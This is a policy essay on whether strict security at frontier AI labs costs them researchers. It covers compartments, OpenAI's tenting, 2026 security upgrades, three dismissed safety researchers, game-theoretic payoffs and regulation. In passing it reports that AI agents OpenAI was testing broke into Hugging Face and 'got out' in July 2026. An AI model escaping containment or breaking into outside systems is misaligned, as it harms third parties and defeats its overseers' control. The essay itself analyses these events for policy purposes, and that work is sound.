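Compartments reduce what each departing researcher can reveal, but they help much less when many people leave. Suppose a lab has 20 equally important secrets and every researcher knows all of them. The first person to join a rival could reveal all 20. If the lab instead divides its staff evenly into ten compartments with two secrets each, five people who leave at random for the same rival would together know about eight secrets. Ten would know about 13, and 25 would know nearly all of them.

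So even if compartments doubled the departures to that rival from five to ten, the lab would keep more of its secrets than it did when everyone knew everything. With 25 departures, most of the benefit would be gone. The example assumes that people who leave tell their new employer everything they know, which the law and their contracts often forbid, so it overstates the leak in both kinds of lab. But it does show why a lab that compartmentalizes its research also has to retain its researchers.

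An American rival that hires a few researchers is a much smaller worry than a foreign state. But once an insight has spread to four labs, a spy can steal it from the one with the weakest security.

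## What happened where employers tightened security

Several AI companies have tightened their security rules since 2024. Their staff's reactions are more direct evidence about premise 2 than surveys about hypothetical jobs, but they are still hard to interpret. No company applied its new rules to a random half of its researchers for comparison, and something else usually changed at about the same time, such as a rival's pay offers or a public scandal.

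### Compartments at OpenAI

McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI began restricting information inside the company in the summer of 2024. It tightened the rules further after January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The new rules could do little to prevent distillation, since any customer can get answers from ChatGPT. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said it was not reacting to a specific breach.

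SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a July 2025 Financial Times story about OpenAI's security rules. Under a practice called "tenting", employees could see a project's code and data only if OpenAI had cleared them for that project. OpenAI also vetted staff more closely, required fingerprint scans in sensitive areas, blocked internet connections by default and kept some systems off outside networks. While the company was developing o1, a model that works through problems before it answers, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

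Formal compartments of this kind appear at ISL3 on RAND's scale for know-how, so OpenAI had probably gone well beyond ordinary office security for a few projects. It did not do so everywhere, since the shared code store that Hacktron's researchers reached in July 2026 held details of many unrelated projects.

Staff complained about the compartments. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that OpenAI later gave more people access to the specific things they needed. City AM reported that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

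That complaint applies mostly to badly drawn compartments. Suppose a project has ten secrets and a researcher on another team needs two of them. With all-or-nothing access, the lab has to show her all ten or withhold the two she needs. With finer compartments, she gets only those two, so she can do her work and has less to take to a rival if she leaves. This adds administrative work, because someone has to decide what each person needs and keep the list up to date.

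None of these accounts mentions a resignation over the rules. But they are all based on one newspaper story, whose unnamed sources may not have included anyone who left. By Zeki's count, OpenAI still hired far more technical people than it lost in 2025, so the rules didn't stop it from recruiting. It is harder to say whether the rules pushed some people out, because Meta made its best-known offers that same summer.

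Prestige may have made the rules easier to bear for the people in o1's compartment. They were working on one of the company's most important projects, and clearance may have felt more like a promotion than a restriction. Their colleagues outside the compartment didn't get that prestige. If this guess is right, a lab with tight compartments should worry most about researchers who are good enough for the key projects but aren't on them.

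### Security upgrades in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted at the end of August, says the company did this because it thought its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its employees were using AI agents on a scale that its older monitoring did not suit.

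About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could go back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Much of the burden was therefore temporary, and the lasting changes mostly limit machines and accounts. Fewer people and programs have standing access to the systems that hold model weights, and Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Researchers may notice both changes, but neither involves their bank records or holidays. Anthropic probably still lacked strict security, since Cathedral Systems said in October that it had read the company's internal staff channels.

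OpenAI tightened security more suddenly, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then examined each type of job to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused certain training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs until they met higher standards. OpenAI later reported that one of these larger runs restarted on 28 August.

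OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In early August, members of its technical staff had said at a security conference that the company was slowing tests while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had a reason to stress the sacrifice, because officials were asking how its agents had got out. But it was also preparing to sell shares, which makes it unlikely that it invented the delays.

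These delays bear on the productivity argument, and most of them happen only once. A two-week pause takes about 4 per cent of a year from the work that stops, whereas the permanent 10 per cent slowdown that Aschenbrenner imagined would take more than five weeks a year from every project. Any lasting slowdown would matter more to a strict lab that has to compete for years, but OpenAI hasn't said how much slower its researchers work now that the pauses are over.

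Software may take on some of the permanent burden. In a blog post, OpenAI's president says that AI now assesses almost all the company's security alerts before any person sees them (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). He wants the company's tools to fix flaws before release rather than produce more warnings for people to check. If this works, a lab could watch its systems more closely without adding much to anyone's workload. But Brockman is also recommending OpenAI's products to his readers, and he doesn't discuss whether researchers find the new controls easy to work under.

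Neither company has published anything on how its staff reacted to these changes. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted wide attention, but he left because he feared the company's future models, not because of its security rules. Three people who worked on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, left the following month. The engineer Thariq Shihipar and Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, announced on 24 October that they were leaving. Cat Wu, who led the product, left six days later and soon joined OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). Shihipar wanted a break before starting something new. Wu gave no reason, though she praised OpenAI's reach and attention to products.

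Strict security is unlikely to explain Wu's move. Most teams at Anthropic had returned to normal work months before she left, although the pause on new features might well have frustrated a head of product. At OpenAI she will also work with Thibault Sottiaux, who according to NDTV had recently taken charge of securing the company's internal systems.

These upgrades may have caused so little visible trouble because their purpose was containment. Staff had just watched AI agents attack real companies, and in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Employees with those concerns would probably accept a delay of a few weeks. They might be less willing to accept a permanent rule, or one designed to catch spies among their colleagues.

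### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers caused much more protest than its training pauses. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

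The investigators suspected three OpenAI employees of leaking details of model designs to an outside safety researcher. They found on the employees' phones that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The researcher denies leaking anything to the news site The Information.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told the American broadcaster NPR, whose story KJZZ republished, that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders refer to a breach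 of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own account. The company has not published the details.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups.

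Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

Outsiders can't determine who is right because the company keeps its evidence private, but both sides describe a dispute about what was permitted. OpenAI says its policies are clear. In an open letter, the researchers wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also pointed out that OpenAI was still writing some of its procedures during the investigation.

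Stricter rules might have caused less trouble here. If OpenAI had kept personal phones out of sensitive research, as RAND suggests at ISL3, and given Korbak an approved way to exchange messages with the evaluators, its investigators would have had less reason to ask for his phone. Anthropic took roughly this approach when it gave METR "employee-like access" that autumn. It told its staff to share information with the evaluators except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, which is a rule employees can follow without guessing. Neither Anthropic's rule nor OpenAI's policy would stop someone determined to leak from using a private phone at home.

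Since OpenAI dismissed the three, their departures don't count as resignations over security. Their colleagues' reactions would be better evidence. Korbak said some had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of a dispute, but it is plausible, because people who had just seen three colleagues dismissed would probably be careful for a while. Wang publicly urged employees to take a stand, but none of the reports mentions anyone who resigned in sympathy.

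If Korbak is right that researchers are nervous about what they are allowed to say, the lack of public complaints is weaker evidence than it seems. Such researchers are unlikely to tell a reporter that the new rules are unbearable, even after they have left.

The three researchers' cases also give some reason to doubt that a strict lab could staff itself with people who care about safety. All three wanted AI companies to be more cautious, but their work involved outside evaluators, and Korbak had complained inside the company that METR would get too little access. People who worry about what a stolen model could do may also worry about what a lab could do in secret, so they may welcome tighter protection for model weights but resist limits on talking to outside safety groups.

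### Limits on what researchers may publish or say

Meta provides the clearest link between a restriction and a possible resignation. In 2025 the company tightened its internal review of publications from FAIR, its long-established research division, and some employees said this limited their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, clashed with the company over the rules and considered stepping down that September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. He left around the end of the year to found his own company.

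But LeCun had other reasons to leave. According to The Decoder, he considered stepping down partly because Meta had named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs. LeCun also openly rejects large language models as a path to advanced AI, while Meta was reorganising its work around them. He might well have left even if the publication rules hadn't changed.

LeCun's position was also unusual because he was famous enough to raise money for his own lab and had spent years defending open research. A typical researcher would find it harder to leave and might mind the review less. As at Google DeepMind, the complaints came from people who had joined a research organisation and saw it turning into something else.

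Google DeepMind's staff in Britain objected to a different restriction in the autumn of 2026. A non-disparagement clause in their contracts barred them from criticising Google, even after they left, with no time limit. The clause attracted attention on 21 October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC about it. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit for the same reason, published the text the same day. Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion, where some posted an emoji that read "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

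Google partly backed down within two weeks. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had removed the lifelong restriction from the terms for new hires. Existing contracts stayed the same, so current staff had to rely on the executive's assurance.

The clause was a contract term that could not stop a spy, so Google could drop it without weakening the protection of its models. British law already voids such terms where they would prevent certain disclosures in the public interest, including warnings about dangers to health and safety. One employee suspected that the clause served mainly to intimidate people.

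The dispute still shows that staff can change a rule without leaving. Anyone who predicts resignations from the strength of a protest may overlook this. Employees have a good reason to stay and complain if they expect it to work, and are more likely to look for another job once they have given up on changing the rules.

### Secrecy in other fields

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says that merely copying good practice from secretive hedge funds would protect AI labs much better against ordinary economic espionage. His example of quantitative trading firms, which trade using mathematical models, also suggests that a company can keep its methods secret and still attract very able people.

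It would take more evidence to show that a frontier lab could do the same. Aschenbrenner gives no figures on how many people these firms lose, what they pay or how they treat staff who resign. A firm could lose many people and still keep its secrets, as long as those who left stayed quiet or waited long enough before joining a competitor. The firms he heard about also succeeded, and a firm that had lost its best people to a laxer rival might no longer exist to be an example.

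People who join a trading firm probably expect secrecy from the first day. Machine learning grew out of universities, where researchers discussed their work openly, and many people at the labs joined while some of that openness remained. The trading firms are therefore better evidence of what secrecy a lab could require of new recruits than of how its existing staff would react to a sudden change.

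Aschenbrenner also gives an example of scientists who did face such a change. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission, in case Nazi Germany used it to build a bomb. Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, and most physicists at first refused Szilard's request. They changed their minds as the military danger became clear.

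So researchers' dislike of secrecy can weaken when they understand the reason for it, which means that F, the value a researcher places on her freedom, isn't fixed. But the physicists were facing an enemy that many of them knew at first hand, and they were deciding as a profession what to publish. A single AI company would find it harder to persuade its staff to keep secrets from China while its competitors carried on as before.

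### Which restrictions people resisted

Most of the protests concerned limits on communication with colleagues at OpenAI, outside evaluators, other scientists or the public. Fingerprint scans, offline computers and blocked internet connections don't seem to have provoked a separate public dispute. That fits the guess that researchers care more about whom they can talk to than which machines they use.

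News reports would make limits on communication look more important than other security rules even if both drove out equally many people. People who object to limits on speech tend to be outspoken, and a dismissed safety researcher is more newsworthy than an engineer who quit over locked-down laptops.

Departures are much rarer than protests in these accounts. LeCun's is the only one anyone has linked to a new restriction, which was at most one of several causes. Liguori and Kirsch objected to the clause, but they resigned over military work.

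None of the reports mentions a company raising pay to compensate staff for new rules. Employers that responded to complaints usually changed the rule. OpenAI gave people access to more of what they needed, and Google dropped the lifelong clause for new hires. Both changes were probably much cheaper than a general raise, and neither obviously weakened security. This suggests that a lab should consider redesigning an unpopular rule before assuming it must choose between the rule and its staff.

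A lab could lose people over tighter security without it making the news. By SignalFire's figures, OpenAI loses about 18 per cent of its staff a year. A lab with 1,000 researchers and the same rate would lose about 45 in an average quarter, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by six or seven. If a new security rule drove out ten more people in one quarter, the total of 55 would hardly stand out, even to the lab's managers. If that continued for a year, the lab would lose 220 people instead of 180, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

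Even a year of good records wouldn't prove that the rule was responsible for a change in resignations, since a rival might have raised its offers in the same months. A lab could test this by introducing the rule team by team, in random order, and comparing resignations between teams that already had it and teams that were still waiting. Some rules, such as a ban on phones in a shared building, would be hard to stagger. Travel reports and background checks would be easier, and their effects on resignations are also the hardest to guess from the cases so far.

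## Whether common rules would remove the problem

None of the evidence so far shows how many researchers a lab with strict security would lose. Even a large loss would be an argument only against one lab adopting strict security alone, unless a rule for every competing lab would fail or do more harm than good.

### When strict security pays for a single lab

A lab that looks only at its own finances gains from strict security if

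Δp × L > S + W

Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of a serious theft, and L is what the theft would cost the lab. S is the yearly cost of losing staff or paying them to stay, and W is the yearly cost of slower work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that strict security cuts the chance of theft from 20 to 8 per cent a year, and that a theft would cost the lab $5 billion. The benefit is 12 per cent of $5 billion, or $600 million a year. If losing staff costs $200 million a year (S) and slower work costs $500 million (W), the lab loses $100 million a year from strict security, so premise 4 is true of that lab. Without the staff costs, it would gain $100 million a year. So losing staff can turn strict security from a net gain into a net loss, even when slower work costs the lab more.

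A lab may bear only a small part of the total harm from a security failure. In its proposal for a national security programme, IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a company's model for use in a future war. The weakness wouldn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to prevent it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in other industries, describes a similar problem at chemical plants. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and an attack could harm them far more than it harmed the owner.

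If a stolen model caused another $15 billion of harm to people outside the lab, the yearly benefit of strict security would rise to $2.4 billion. Strict security would probably cost society less than the $700 million it would cost the lab, because a raise only moves money from the lab to its staff, and a researcher who joins a rival still does research.

A leak can also hurt a lab more than it hurts society. If a method for running models cheaply leaks to an American competitor, the lab loses an advantage, but its customers get lower prices. The gap between private and public losses is therefore a better reason to protect the weights of dangerous models than to protect ordinary commercial know-how.

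Laxer rivals also reduce Δp, because a spy can steal a shared method from whichever lab guards it least. Mitch and colleagues found this "weak link" problem in the electricity grid, where one careless utility can endanger the others.

### Two labs that would both gain from strict security

Suppose, again with invented figures, that labs A and B each have 1,000 researchers. A lab that adopts strict security cuts its own expected theft losses by $400 million a year. It also saves the other lab $200 million, because a foreign competitor using secrets stolen from either lab would take customers from both. But strict security slows the lab's work, which costs it $300 million.

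If only one lab is strict, 100 of its researchers move to the other. Each departure costs the strict lab $3 million and is worth $2 million to the lax one. If both labs are strict, nobody moves. The table gives each lab's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both staying lax.

| | B is lax | B is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **A is lax** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +400, B: −200 |
| **A is strict** | A: −200, B: +400 | A: +300, B: +300 |

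A does better by staying lax whatever B does. If B is lax, A gets nothing instead of losing $200 million, and if B is strict, A gets $400 million instead of $300 million. B faces the same choice, so both stay lax and get nothing, though each would have had $300 million if both had been strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The talent argument is right that each lab does worse by being strict on its own, which is also a good reason to require both to be strict.

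The result depends heavily on how many researchers would move. In the next table only that number changes.

| Share who leave a lab that is strict alone | Strict lab | Lax rival | What each lab prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +40 | +240 | To be strict, whatever the other does |
| 4% | −20 | +280 | To do the same as the other |
| 10% | −200 | +400 | To be lax, whatever the other does |

With these payoffs, there is no dilemma at 2 per cent, and a sensible lab would adopt strict security without waiting for the other. At 4 per cent, each lab is willing to be strict if it can count on the other to be strict too, so a believable promise might be enough. The range in which a promise works is about 3.3 to 5 per cent. Above that, each lab would gain by breaking the promise, so only an enforced rule would work.

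Nobody knows how many researchers would leave over stricter security rules, and the number surely differs between a rule about phones and a rule about bank records. The case for a common rule is stronger if many would leave, because labs could probably manage without one if very few would.

Slower work can create the same dilemma even if no one resigns. If W were $500 million in this example, a lab that adopted strict security alone would lose $100 million, while each lab would still gain $100 million if both did. Evidence that researchers are loyal would therefore not prove that labs will protect themselves voluntarily.

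In practice, more than two labs compete, and one holdout may be enough to undermine an agreement. If four labs became strict and a tenth of the researchers at each wanted to leave, a fifth lab could choose from 400 experienced applicants. It couldn't use them all equally well, but it would have more reason to stay lax than lab B has in the table.

### How much a 10 per cent slowdown would cost a country

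In his commons argument in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner weighed a 10 per cent slowdown in research against the loss of every secret. He made up the 10 per cent figure as an illustration, and real security measures could slow research by more or less than that.

He was also comparing total theft with no theft, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose America keeps 40 per cent of its progress secret under lax security, and strict security would slow that progress by 10 per cent. If strict security raised the secret share to 60 per cent, America would keep 54 per cent of what it could have discovered at full speed. If strict security raised the share only to 44 per cent, America would keep just under 40 per cent and would have slowed down without any gain. In general, strict security that slows progress by 10 per cent is worthwhile on this measure only if it raises the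 secret share by more than a ninth of its previous level.

The growth of a national lead also depends on the difference between two speeds, so a small slowdown can remove much of it. Suppose American labs make twelve months of progress a year and Chinese labs make ten. Without theft, the American lead grows by two months a year. A 10 per cent slowdown cuts American progress to 10.8 months, so the lead grows by only 0.8 months. If the Chinese labs made eleven months of progress, the American lead would shrink even with perfect secrecy. Aschenbrenner thought American research was far ahead, which makes the slowdown easier to tolerate, but his conclusion is much weaker if the two countries are close.

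He also favored starting early because he expected the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and he thought labs that had tightened security gradually would suffer less than labs that had to do everything at once. Gradual change would probably cause fewer resignations too.

In the 80,000 Hours collection, Karnofsky proposed more modest minimum requirements, which he would attach to any licence for frontier developers. But he thought governments should arguably go further and treat every model as top secret, with isolated networks and other "incredibly painful stuff".

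A minimum standard solves the staffing problem only for security up to that minimum. If the law required SL3, a lab that wanted SL5 would still compete with laxer rivals, though its researchers would notice less of a difference than if those rivals were at SL1. Karnofsky also suggested that an international monitoring system could look for stolen models and punish the thieves. That would discourage theft without requiring anything of researchers, but it would need far more cooperation between governments than a national security rule would.

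### What happened when other industries adopted common rules

Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity, hospitals, payment cards and government contractors. They concluded that common requirements can reduce the competitive penalty for investing in security if companies trust that their peers must meet the same standard. That trust matters most in the 4 per cent case above, where each lab wants to be strict as long as the other is.

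Companies' own assurances have proved unreliable. The Department of Defense at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor login. American health regulators also relied on self-assessment for years, and when they began auditing, they found that many organisations had no basic safeguards for electronic records. Some electricity companies didn't fully follow their industry's voluntary standards, and Congress gave the industry's standards body enforcement powers in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

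AI labs should be easier to inspect in one respect, because there are few frontier developers and a small team could visit each of them often. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the regulator had only 60 investigators. But inspectors of AI labs would need rare expertise, and the labs would be trying to hire the same people.

Mitch and colleagues rated four ways to govern AI security by the protection each would probably provide. The table's last column adds an inference about where unhappy researchers could go.

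| Approach | Labs covered | Expected security | Laxer employers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All high-risk developers | High | Foreign labs, smaller developers |
| Conditions on federal business | Labs that want federal customers | Medium | Labs that give up federal work |
| Industry certification | Labs that join | Medium-low | Labs that stay out |
| Self-regulation with government help | Labs that volunteer | Low | Any lab that prefers to be lax |

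Only government standards would come close to ensuring that a strict lab had no American rival with laxer security. In the study's illustration, even these standards target roughly SL3 to SL4, so they would not require rivals to match a lab that wanted SL5.

The penalties in the illustration also look like a weak deterrent. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continued. But the regulator would normally begin with a corrective plan and fine only a lab that failed to carry it out. A lab could stay lax until an inspector caught it, fix the problem within the deadline and pay nothing. Frequent inspections would probably do more than large fines, because a lax lab would have less time to attract other labs' staff. The regulator could also suspend training at a lab that repeatedly broke the rules, which most labs would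 fear more than a fine.

The study is a limited guide to AI labs because the researchers interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom currently worked at a lab, and had too little public data to say which rules had produced the best security. AI researchers may also find it easier than staff in the older industries to avoid strict security by changing employers. Every American nuclear plant needs a licence, so an engineer who dislikes the security at one can't move to an unlicensed plant.

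### Badly designed rules

The government could impose the wrong rules on everyone. Official cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites went more than ten years without a review, and some companies said it no longer applied to them. An outdated common rule would be worse than one lab's mistake, because researchers couldn't escape it by changing jobs and labs couldn't learn from a rival that had tried something better.

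Mitch and colleagues describe an alternative in which the government sets the result and each company chooses how to achieve it. For example, a regulator might require a lab to stop foreign intelligence services from copying its weights, and then review the lab's plan. The lab could then replace a rule its staff hated with one they minded less.

If a flexible rule lets each lab choose its own measures, the lab that persuades the regulator to accept the least intrusive plan will find it easiest to recruit. Its rivals will then ask for the same treatment, and the common rule may slowly become lax. A regulator could limit this by setting the same requirements for all labs on the measures that researchers dislike most, such as the depth of background checks, and leaving labs free to choose their hardware and software. Shared background checks would also spare researchers from repeating the process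 when they moved between labs.

A common rule wouldn't remove the harm that nationality limits cause, so it should avoid such limits as far as possible and restrict access to particular secrets instead. That won't satisfy officials who think some foreign governments can pressure almost any of their citizens with family at home, and those officials may be right about the most sensitive work.

### Where researchers could still go

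The most worrying departures are to other countries. Few people would emigrate to avoid a background check, but a researcher who already has family, friends and job offers abroad might, and she would take her knowledge beyond the reach of American courts.

Suppose eight researchers a year left each strict lab for foreign competitors. In the earlier example, strict security prevented $2.4 billion of expected harm a year. If slower work cost society $500 million, the eight would have to do $1.9 billion of damage, or nearly $240 million each, before the rule did more harm than good. One person who knew an important secret might do that much damage, though eight average engineers probably wouldn't. Compartments would limit the damage. America could also reduce the problem by agreeing on similar standards with Britain and other allies. Agreement with China is much less likely, though a Chinese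 lab with valuable secrets of its own might also have strict security.

Start-ups are easier to cover. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the strictest requirements might apply to any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, whatever the company's size. A start-up could then escape the rule only while its models were well behind the frontier, and having to work on such models would put off many of the researchers a leading lab most wants to keep.

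But a fixed threshold would become outdated. If training methods kept improving about threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, and each reduction would extend the rules to smaller companies. Security rules for defence contractors have already driven some small businesses out of that market, so extending the rules could also reduce competition among AI developers.

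Developers that publish their weights are harder to fit into a common rule, because a lab has no reason to guard a file for years if it plans to let everyone download it. Such a lab will always be less strict about weights, and it will appeal most to researchers who value openness very highly. Those researchers may also publish what they learned at their last job, which would be a worse leak than telling one competitor.

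The risk from researchers leaving for open developers is partly self-limiting. Ambitious researchers have less reason to work on open models that are far behind the frontier. When open models are close to it, closed models are less worth stealing because anyone can download something nearly as good. The danger is greatest in between, when an open developer is strong enough to attract good researchers but still lacks a few important methods that they could bring with them.

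Other researchers would leave the field. Some can afford to retire, and others could go to universities or finance. The public would lose their work, which may be serious in areas such as safety research. But these departures do much less than moves to a rival to stop labs from adopting strict security, because no competitor gains the researchers and every lab under the rule would lose some people this way.

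### The rules that exist in late 2026

The United States does not yet have a rule that clearly requires strict security and binds all the leading labs. The best-known agreement, the White House accord of 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

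The accord deals more with model behavior than with model theft. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes terms that commit companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure the models don't hack other systems. Each company also promises an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the quoted terms mentions stolen weights or staff vetting.

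Each company also finds its own auditor. The accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one lab can't easily tell whether another is keeping its word. The signatories did agree to meet and develop shared standards, which could cover protection against theft. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves, which seems fair for now.

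The text of American defence law goes further. A provision that Congress enacted in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to write security requirements for companies that supply the department with AI. The requirements must cover model weights, source code and the methods used to develop a system. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems, which could mean strict security in the sense used here.

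The provision also requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It mentions insider threats within the department's own workforce but doesn't specify what a contractor's researchers would have to accept. It sets no deadline for the requirements, only for a progress report to Congress, due by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The department's general cybersecurity programme for contractors began with a law for the 2020 budget year and wasn't final until the autumn of 2025, so labs may wait a long time for the AI requirements.

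Even after the requirements take effect, a lab will be able to avoid them by refusing defence contracts. Researchers who dislike the rules could then move to that lab, just as they could move to lab B in the table. But if every leading lab wants the Pentagon as a customer, a contract condition could work almost like a common rule.

A separate section of the same act requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Labs could use this guidance without a contract, but they would also be free to ignore it. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting duties for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate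 bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

The federal government has avoided anything like Karnofsky's licence. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers give agencies early access to their models but expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to the July 2026 edition of *AI: The Washington Report*. But a draft bill in the House of Representatives would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

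The European Union comes closest to a common rule. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate protection against cyberattack, and the duty covers American labs that offer their models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. Under the code, developers should state which attackers they plan to stop, and these must include insiders and outside criminals. That is roughly SL3, although developers should also consider other likely attackers as their models improve. "Adequate" is open to interpretation, and the duty does not clearly require compartments or the vetting of private lives.

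### Whether rivals are still laxer

A lab that wants to tighten security one step further may have few laxer rivals to worry about. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their rules in 2026, and outsiders still broke into both companies, so neither can have been very far ahead of the other. Written commitments were weak when IFP published its proposal. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no particular level. Both companies may have higher standards now, and when all competitors are improving their security, a researcher who dislikes the rules at one lab has less reason to leave for another.

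A lab that moved alone to SL4 or SL5 would probably be stricter than all its rivals, so premise 3 is plausible for that move, though it is doubtful for the next small step.

The labs say they would welcome restraint that applied to everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves. It also quotes New York state legislator Alex Bores accusing technology companies of saying one thing in public while their lobbyists do the opposite. A company that believes the talent argument should want a common security rule, so its lobbying on such a rule would be a fair test of its sincerity.

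Security may be easier to agree on than a pause. In the 80,000 Hours collection, Rob Wiblin suggested that people worried about national security and people worried about human extinction could both support very high security for frontier models. His guest Tantum Collins, a policy researcher, agreed. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the country can't pause because China won't. That is an argument against slowing down, but also for stopping China from copying American models. A government that shared both concerns would look first for measures that protect weights without causing much delay, which are mostly the ones researchers mind least.

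### If AI systems do more of the research

Axios also reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". How much such systems would reduce the harm of losing human researchers depends on what work is left to people.

Suppose a lab loses a tenth of its researchers. If AI systems do 80 per cent of the research without supervision and people do the rest, the lab loses about 2 per cent of its output. But if people still have to choose every project and check every result, it could lose the full 10 per cent. And if automation has tripled the lab's output, it loses three times as much work as before with each person who leaves. Current AI systems seem comparable to interns, who normally need a supervisor, so the second case seems closer to the present, at least for senior researchers.

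Automation also makes a theft more serious. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China stole the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself. Even a country that had been far behind could then run many copies and catch up quickly. Suppose that, in the first example, automation doubled both the cost of losing staff, to $400 million, and the lab's loss from a theft, to $10 billion. Strict security would then bring $1.2 billion in benefits for $900 million in costs, so a lab that had been right to refuse it would now be right to adopt it.

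Slower work might become a larger problem than resignations, because AI agents don't resign over background checks but can run many more experiments than people can. If a lab runs fifty times as many experiments and two people have to approve each one, waiting for approval will hold up all the work. The lab could let software approve most experiments if it trusted the software to detect an agent doing something it shouldn't. A common rule would slow every American lab in the same way, but a foreign lab not bound by the rule could catch up with all of them.
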